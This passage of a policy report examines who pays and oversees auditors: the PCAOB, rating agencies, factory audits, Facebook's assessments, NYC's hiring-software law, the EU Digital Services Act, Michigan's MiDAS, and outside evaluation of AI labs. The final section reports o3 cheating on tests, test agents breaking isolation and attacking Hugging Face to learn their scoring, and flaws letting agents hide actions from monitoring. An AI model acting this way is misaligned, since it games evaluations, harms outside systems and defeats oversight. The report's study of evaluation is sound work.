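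Later evidence on competition was mixed. Bae, Kang and Wang argued in 2015 that the industries where Fitch had grown also differed in other ways, and once they allowed for this they found no sign that competition inflated ratings. Xia studied Egan-Jones, a competitor that charged investors, and found that S&P's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones started to rate it. Agencies that compete for issuers' fees can win business by being lenient, but an agency that sells to investors needs accurate ratings to attract customers, and those ratings can also expose other agencies' mistakes.

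In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose the agency themselves. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never created the system.

### Who pays for a factory audit

Clothing brands and other large buyers use private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on wages, hours and safety. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

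Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male. The finding on repeat visits supports changing the individuals who inspect a factory, although the American results on changing audit partners were mostly negative. Replacing a factory auditor who spends a day or two on site probably loses less knowledge than replacing a partner who must understand a multinational's accounts.

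Nobody repeated these audits to check their accuracy, and factories that pay for their own audits may simply be better run. Better management is a less likely explanation for the result on training, because a hazard such as a blocked fire exit is the same whoever inspects it.

### Which rules have support

| Rule | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the auditors | Better audits where the PCAOB had access, even for clients whose audits it doesn't inspect | Inspectors don't choose audits at random; audit fees rise |
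| Stop the auditee from choosing and paying | The Gujarat trial, S&P's switch and the factory audits | Little direct evidence from company accounts, because companies nearly always pay their auditor |
| Restrict other services | Some early links with manipulated profits; the experiment on audit partners | Several studies found no harm |
| Rotate the partner | More corrections to accounts in China | Almost no effect in the United States |
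| Rotate the firm | A firm that must leave has less reason to please the client | Weaker early years and extra cost in Italy |
| Encourage competition | Better ratings after an investor-paid agency entered | Possibly worse ratings when agencies compete for issuers' fees |

Inspection and separation from the payer have the strongest support. The three studies of payment have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all their results. The Gujarat study was a true experiment but changed several things at once. The bond study isolates the change of payer but does not directly test accuracy. The factory study is very large but compares factories that may not be alike.

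### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

Inspection is one of the rules best supported by evidence, but in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, which carries it out. The bill would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year and barred the SEC from collecting the fee that pays for most of it. According to *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* (Flook, 2025), the SEC's budget request set aside up to $100 million for the work, about a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending. Republican supporters wanted to cut waste and duplication. Critics doubted that the SEC could quickly build a comparable inspection service or renegotiate dozens of agreements that let inspectors work abroad, including the one with China.

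A House committee approved the plan on 30 April 2025. The full House passed it on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 as part of a much larger tax and spending bill, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the plan didn't belong in a budget bill that could pass with a simple majority. The plan would therefore have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the Senate dropped it. The PCAOB survived because of a procedural rule, and a future Congress could try again with an ordinary bill.

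### Control through appointments and money

The SEC already has most of the important powers over the PCAOB. It appoints the members, approves the rules and sets the spending limits. Since *Free Enterprise Fund*, it has also been able to dismiss members without giving a reason. After *Slaughter*, the president can very probably dismiss SEC commissioners in the same way.

In January 2026 the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at the accounting firm Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019, according to a notice from the SEC (2026). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows this because accountants can chair the board if they have not practised in the past five years. An inspector of auditors needs to understand auditing, but someone who spent a whole career at one of the largest firms may also be more sympathetic to the firms' complaints.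 JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such changes are normal under a new administration. The SEC also removed a PCAOB chairman in 2021, under a Democratic president.

The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, down 9.4 percent from 2025, and the fee fell by 18.4 percent to $306 million (SEC, 2026). The chairman's pay fell by 52 percent and other members' by 42 percent. Staff numbers were due to fall from 864 to 817 over the year (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which will be about 12 percent below 2025 if the SEC agrees (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Salaries and other staff costs make up about three-quarters of spending (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic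 Move*), so further cuts would probably mean fewer inspectors. The cuts so far are far milder than those to Hungary's Fiscal Council or the oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security.

### Narrower powers and fewer findings

In March 2026 the SEC advertised for staff to run its own group for enforcing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over from the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors, although the SEC hasn't said so. It would have a respectable reason, because the law requires the PCAOB to keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms drag them out to delay the bad publicity. The PCAOB still has an enforcement division, which it reorganised into five specialised units in November (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization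 Means For Enforcement*).

Logothetis also plans to have inspectors look less at individual audits and more at firms' quality control systems, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A good system could improve every audit a firm does, including those that are never inspected. But reading a firm's procedures doesn't show whether staff followed them, and the studies in favour of inspection measured a programme that examined actual audits. The PCAOB has also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it planned to close its office for investors' concerns, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

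Inspectors are already reporting far fewer problems at the four largest audit firms. They found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that luck alone would produce a fall as large as the four firms' fall from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend pointed to a 2025 rate of 14 to 17 percent.

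Kramer suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected. Both bodies can change a finding in private. The PCAOB had dated all four firms' reports the same day the year before, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative. Other explanations are possible, since the firms had been improving for two years and the PCAOB may have picked less risky audits. If it did pick less risky audits, the calculation about luck would not be evidence about the firms' work.

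Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. An audit committee can ask its own auditor what the draft said, and Congress could probably demand the records. Otherwise, the best independent evidence will be how many companies later have to correct their accounts, and those corrections can take years to appear.

The compulsory fee means that the PCAOB doesn't compete with schools or the army for tax money, but it doesn't protect the PCAOB from the SEC, which decides how much to collect. This matters for AI because Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for their evaluations through a similar fund, with a public body approving its budget in the same way. A law could limit that body's power by setting a minimum budget, but a guaranteed minimum could protect waste. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026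 Budget*, a board member complained that a previous chair had raised the number of deputy general counsels from one to three. A safer minimum would cover only the work the law requires, such as a set number of inspections a year.

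## Audits already required of technology companies and automated systems

The law already requires outside audits of some technology companies and users of automated systems. Facebook has had to hire a privacy assessor since 2012. In 2023, New York City began requiring bias audits of some hiring software, and the European Union began requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Michigan's state auditor had trouble examining a computer system that had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud.

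### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and the FTC's final order of 2012 required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and chose it subject to the FTC's approval. The order didn't require the assessor's reports to be published, and the public has seen them only with large parts blacked out.

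PwC had to certify that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. It tested controls from a list that Facebook's own managers had written. An assessor working from such a list can find that every control works and still miss a risk that none of them addresses.

In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never taken the quiz but were friends of someone who had. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and demanded that the data be deleted, but did not tell the users. In its assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

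Outsiders can't tell from the redacted report whether Facebook had told PwC about Kogan. If Facebook hadn't, PwC lacked information it needed. If Facebook had, PwC either failed to see why the incident mattered or chose not to let it affect its conclusion.

PwC had identified a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. The firm found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how its business partners used the data it shared with them, but passed the company anyway. The public version of the report omitted this finding, which emerged only in late 2018, through a US senator.

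In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about how much data their friends' apps could collect. It also required the assessor to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and barred it from relying primarily on what managers assert. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days. Had that rule been in force, PwC should have heard about Kogan by early 2016. The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

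Facebook still pays the assessor, but the assessments seem to have become more critical. In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on Meta, Facebook's parent company, and cited several gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found. Meta disputed the need for the restrictions. A different firm did the work and the FTC was watching more closely, which could also explain the change. Still, the change suggests that an assessor paid by the company it assesses can be useful if the rules require it to do its own testing.

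### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score or sort job applicants. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a tool that downgraded applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use some of these tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer picks and pays the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website, and tells applicants that it uses the tool.

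The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without violating that law.

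The law applies only if the software replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

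An early version had a wider scope and would have made the companies that build and sell the software responsible for the audits, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study based on interviews with auditors and other experts. Employers and software vendors lobbied while the city was writing the rules, and the duty ended up with employers.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

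These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software isn't covered, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They wrote to employers to check their results, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, which may well have been true for some.

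An employer that has paid for an audit may also decide not to post it, and several auditors told researchers that they had clients who did this. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. If posting a poor result made a $10 million loss in court 5 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of posting would be $500,000. If the city had a 2 percent chance of catching an employer that posted nothing, and then fined it the full $547,500, the expected cost of hiding the result would be only about $11,000.

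The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the Cornell study analysed were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It did not reply when the researchers asked about the report, and may have removed it because it had stopped using the software.

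### What the published bias audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had posted by November 2024. The results look less favourable to the software, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. So some employers do publish unflattering results, but the collection covered only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies.

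The audits also leave out many applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the software had assessed. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the software rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

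When an employer has too little real data, the rules let the auditor use "test data". Some auditors used scores from a random number generator, which show nothing about how the software treats real people. The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same product. A reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, if any did.

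These problems came partly from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software, so the vendor holds the training data and knows how the software works. The auditors Groves interviewed had trouble getting the data they needed. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that firm had failed a tool.

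The second year showed little sign of improvement. The law requires a new audit each year that an employer keeps using a tool, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some companies posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, mostly waited for complaints. But a rejected applicant has no easy way to know that software was involved, let alone whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

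When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits and may gain business from stricter enforcement.

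The Comptroller also repeated the department's own checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Because all 32 companies were included for having published an audit, the comparison tested how well the department read reports. It could not show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit.

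The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because a regulator that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including tracking complaints, monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year, and asking companies to demonstrate their software. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The Cornell study had said that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely used it.

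The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. Under the settlement, workers will be able to send records of their trips directly to the department. A similar channel for hiring software would help, since applicants could report suspicious rejections, but they know far less about the software than delivery workers know about their own trips.

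Local Law 144 has had some benefits. Auditors told Groves that it gave them a standard test and led some companies to take more care with AI generally. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city. That may reduce bias from software, but human recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require an audit of them.

### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

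The EU gives companies less say in whether they are covered. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services are covered, and a company that disagrees has to go to court. The retailers Zalando and Amazon both did so and lost in 2025. But companies count their own users. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million in early 2024, just under the threshold, though that number may be accurate.

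The company chooses and pays its auditor, within limits. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules for financial auditors are similar, and under both sets of rules the auditor still depends on the client for next year's fee.

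The auditor has much stronger rights of access than the auditors in New York. The company must give the auditor all relevant data, allow access to its premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then gives an opinion on the company's compliance with each duty (positive, positive with comments, or negative) and an overall opinion. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers need the detailed results to distinguish a minor lapse from a serious failure.

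If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to respond in writing, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the published version, but the Commission gets the full version.

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act came out in late 2024. Several companies received negative overall opinions, including X, which the consulting firm FTI had audited. Companies accepted some recommendations and disputed others. So auditors will sometimes fail a client that pays them, perhaps more readily here because a negative opinion brings no automatic fine. An auditor under the Act can criticise a company on one duty and praise it on another, whereas PwC had to give an overall verdict on Facebook's controls.

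The criteria for these audits remain a problem. The Act requires companies to be "timely" or "diligent" without always defining those terms. The Commission's audit rules require the company to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who adopts those benchmarks may, like PwC, end up testing the company against the company's own standards. The difficulty is greatest for the Act's broadest duty, to assess and reduce risks to society such as harm to children or elections. An auditor can easily confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the company did enough to reduce the risks.

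### The auditors and the European Commission

Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, which makes it hard to compare the auditors' opinions with the Commission's findings. Their caution was understandable, since the Commission might soon contradict them, but it left gaps on the questions that most needed an independent answer.

The Commission has relied more on testing the services itself. In July 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had done too little to keep illegal products off its site. The Commission's mystery shoppers had found unsafe toys and electronics. The Commission also criticised Temu's risk assessment for relying on general industry information instead of evidence from Temu's own marketplace. An auditor who only checked that the risk assessment existed and followed the right procedure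 would have missed both problems.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram make users go through unnecessary steps to report illegal content, which Meta denied. Anyone can test such a claim by trying to report something. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading users about what a blue checkmark means, keeping a poor public archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, months before the first audit reports were public, so it found these problems without relying on the published audits.

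The audits may still be useful for duties the Commission isn't investigating, since it has limited staff and can't check every large platform's compliance with every duty each year. The reports are published annually, so researchers can also check whether a company has fixed what it promised to fix the year before.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Unlike the others, Michigan's case involved a public auditor with strong legal protection. The legislature appoints the state's Auditor General for eight years and can remove them only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The agencies under audit neither choose nor pay the auditor.

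In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system issued fraud findings, often without a human looking at the case, and the state demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that a review of over 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud. The paper attributes the review to the Auditor General, while other accounts say the agency did it.

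Escher, Banovic and Green, who studied the case in 2026, describe how the Auditor General failed to get usable data because an outside vendor held it. The auditor's independence from the agency could not solve that problem. A right to see an agency's records achieves little if a contractor has them, or can supply them only in a form nobody else can analyse. A government can best prevent this before it buys the software, when it can still refuse a contract that doesn't guarantee its auditor complete records in a documented format.

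An auditor could have discovered that something was badly wrong without understanding the software. If 93 percent of the fraud findings were mistaken, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have contained at least 40 mistakes, which staff could have found by reading the case files. The check would not have explained the errors, but its results would have been a good reason to switch the system off. This kind of check does require readable records of individual cases.

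In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit over the system, suspending automated fraud findings and agreeing to review earlier cases individually. Because the case ended there, the plaintiffs never got full access to the system's internal workings. A separate class action ended in 2024, more than a decade after the system went live, with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each.

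### Four ways to fail

| Regime | Coverage | Criteria | Access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 order | The order named the company | Facebook wrote the controls | Too much reliance on managers' statements | A large fine, seven years later |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers decide | No minimum result; missing data allowed | Vendors often hold the data | Lost complaints and superficial reviews |
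| EU, Digital Services Act | The Commission decides, using companies' user counts | Vague duties; companies supply benchmarks | Strong legal rights | Large fines, mainly after the Commission's own tests |
| Michigan, MiDAS | A state agency, within the Auditor General's remit | Errors could be checked against case files | The vendor held the data | Mostly lawsuits |

Poor coverage does the most damage, because the other safeguards have no effect on a company that is never audited. *Null Compliance* suggests defining coverage by what the software is for, so that any tool that scores or ranks applicants would count, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Measurable thresholds also help. Illinois will use computing power and revenue, both of which a regulator can check, to determine which AI developers need annual audits. Kalkar and colleagues say these audits start in 2028.

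Setting a minimum standard is often easier than improving the audits. Since January 2026, an Illinois employment law has taken this approach by forbidding employers to use AI that discriminates in effect, even unintentionally, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But a ban alone doesn't produce evidence of discrimination, and if the results of a mandatory audit can be used in court, employers have a reason to hide that evidence. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by giving some legal protection to employers that promptly publish bad results and fix the problem. They would have to limit the protection carefully, or employers could use it to avoid compensating people who had already lost a job.

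Facebook's two orders are the clearest before-and-after example of better access. The 2019 order required independent testing and prompt reports of incidents, the two things most obviously missing during the Cambridge Analytica affair, though it did not change who pays. Access rights also need to cover vendors, because an employer or a state agency can't hand over data it doesn't have.

New York could fix much of its enforcement problem with a short form. Every employer above a certain size would state each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and, if it claims the law doesn't apply, explain why. The city would publish the answers, check a random sample and punish false ones. The Cornell students looked at 391 employers and found no audit for 373 of them. Checking a random 40 of those 373 would give the city a rough estimate of how many were breaking the law, which nobody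 has now.

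## Outside evaluation of leading AI developers as it works without a legal duty

Illinois won't require audits of large AI developers until 2028. For now, outsiders who want to examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal safety work mostly need the developer's permission. Developers gave evaluators much more access in 2026 than before, but they still choose who gets it and for how long, and they keep some control over what the public hears.

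### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures how one version of an AI model behaves under set conditions, for example how often it gives useful answers to questions about growing a dangerous virus. An audit of a company's practices examines whether the company keeps its risks under control. The auditor might check who can switch off a safety filter, whether the company monitors every copy of the model that its staff use, and what managers did the last time a test went badly. A model could pass all its tests even if it were easy to steal from the company.

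Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a developer's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company.

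Outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because developers use models internally long before the public can. Apollo is an evaluation company that wants to do the earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but an incident in July 2026 supports it. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it.

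### Early access to models

OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the version it was about to launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). One assessor was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR complained that it had less time with o3 than with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, but it still saw o3 cheat on some of its tests.

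METR had more information when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let it read the model's chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and told it some facts about the training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. That conclusion relied partly on statements from OpenAI that METR could not check. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR published it.

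For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR was assessing the danger from AI agents that the companies use themselves, so it could look at risks that arise before any release. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the most worrying findings have been removed. But no company had to take part, and xAI, another leading American developer, is not among the four.

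### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigate. It first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Nobody could have learned any of this by testing a released model, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

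Six days was too short for people to read all those records. If three investigators each spent eight hours a day reading one item a minute, they would read 8,640 items, or about 12 percent. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, since counting entries in a log takes less judgment than interpreting them.

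Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study". The criticism is fair, but the investigators had already disclosed the limits.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises.

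METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. Access to the code let them find specific faults that OpenAI could fix. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

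OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. The public therefore knew less about possible omissions from this summary than about those from METR's report on the four companies.

### Levels of assurance and minimum conditions

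A reader can easily mistake a short study of one system for a full audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it means | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system. | Yes, as the best existing practice |
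| 2 | The auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and assesses the company as a whole. | Proposed as the next goal for leading developers |
| 3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and examines more of the company. | No |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions. | No |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent its staff use. At level 1, an auditor might test the monitoring on the agents the developer showed it. At level 2, it might also question engineers and compare the list of agents with internal records. At level 4, the auditor would have to establish that the developer wasn't running unmonitored agents on secret computers.

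Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and wait for a period before moving between auditing and development. Standard contract terms would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures, and developers could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change, because a developer may update its model within days of an audit.

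Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that also evaluates AI models. They know the practical problems well, but their employers would gain work and influence if developers adopted the proposal.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It does not set a required level of safety for models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work in its final report. This would help readers see what a developer refused to provide. The standard would put more pressure on developers if evaluators turned down work that fell below the minimum, but a developer could then look for a less strict evaluator.

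### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access close to that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants independent evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic will instead show the information to outsiders, who can then publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

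In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since a detail about how a company trained its model may be both valuable to a rival and essential to judging the model's risks. METR's counterproposals included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

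Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on AI risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

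Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. METR has similar access but less power. A bank can't ask its inspectors to leave, and their regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level will see less but can still publish without Anthropic's approval. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

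Anthropic has also arranged for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, to test its models and check that they behave as intended. Kalkar and colleagues call this a full-service evaluation practice and cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Reuters reports that Anthropic's partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

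Accenture has another reason to want Anthropic to do well. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. American rules forbid financial auditors from having direct business relationships of this kind with their clients. Accenture can provide many more evaluators than METR, a small nonprofit, but METR is better placed to publish findings that hurt Anthropic's sales.

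### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they give the developer time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it needs a firm deadline. Otherwise the developer can postpone an embarrassing report by taking longer to fix the problem.

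On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The agreements have different terms.

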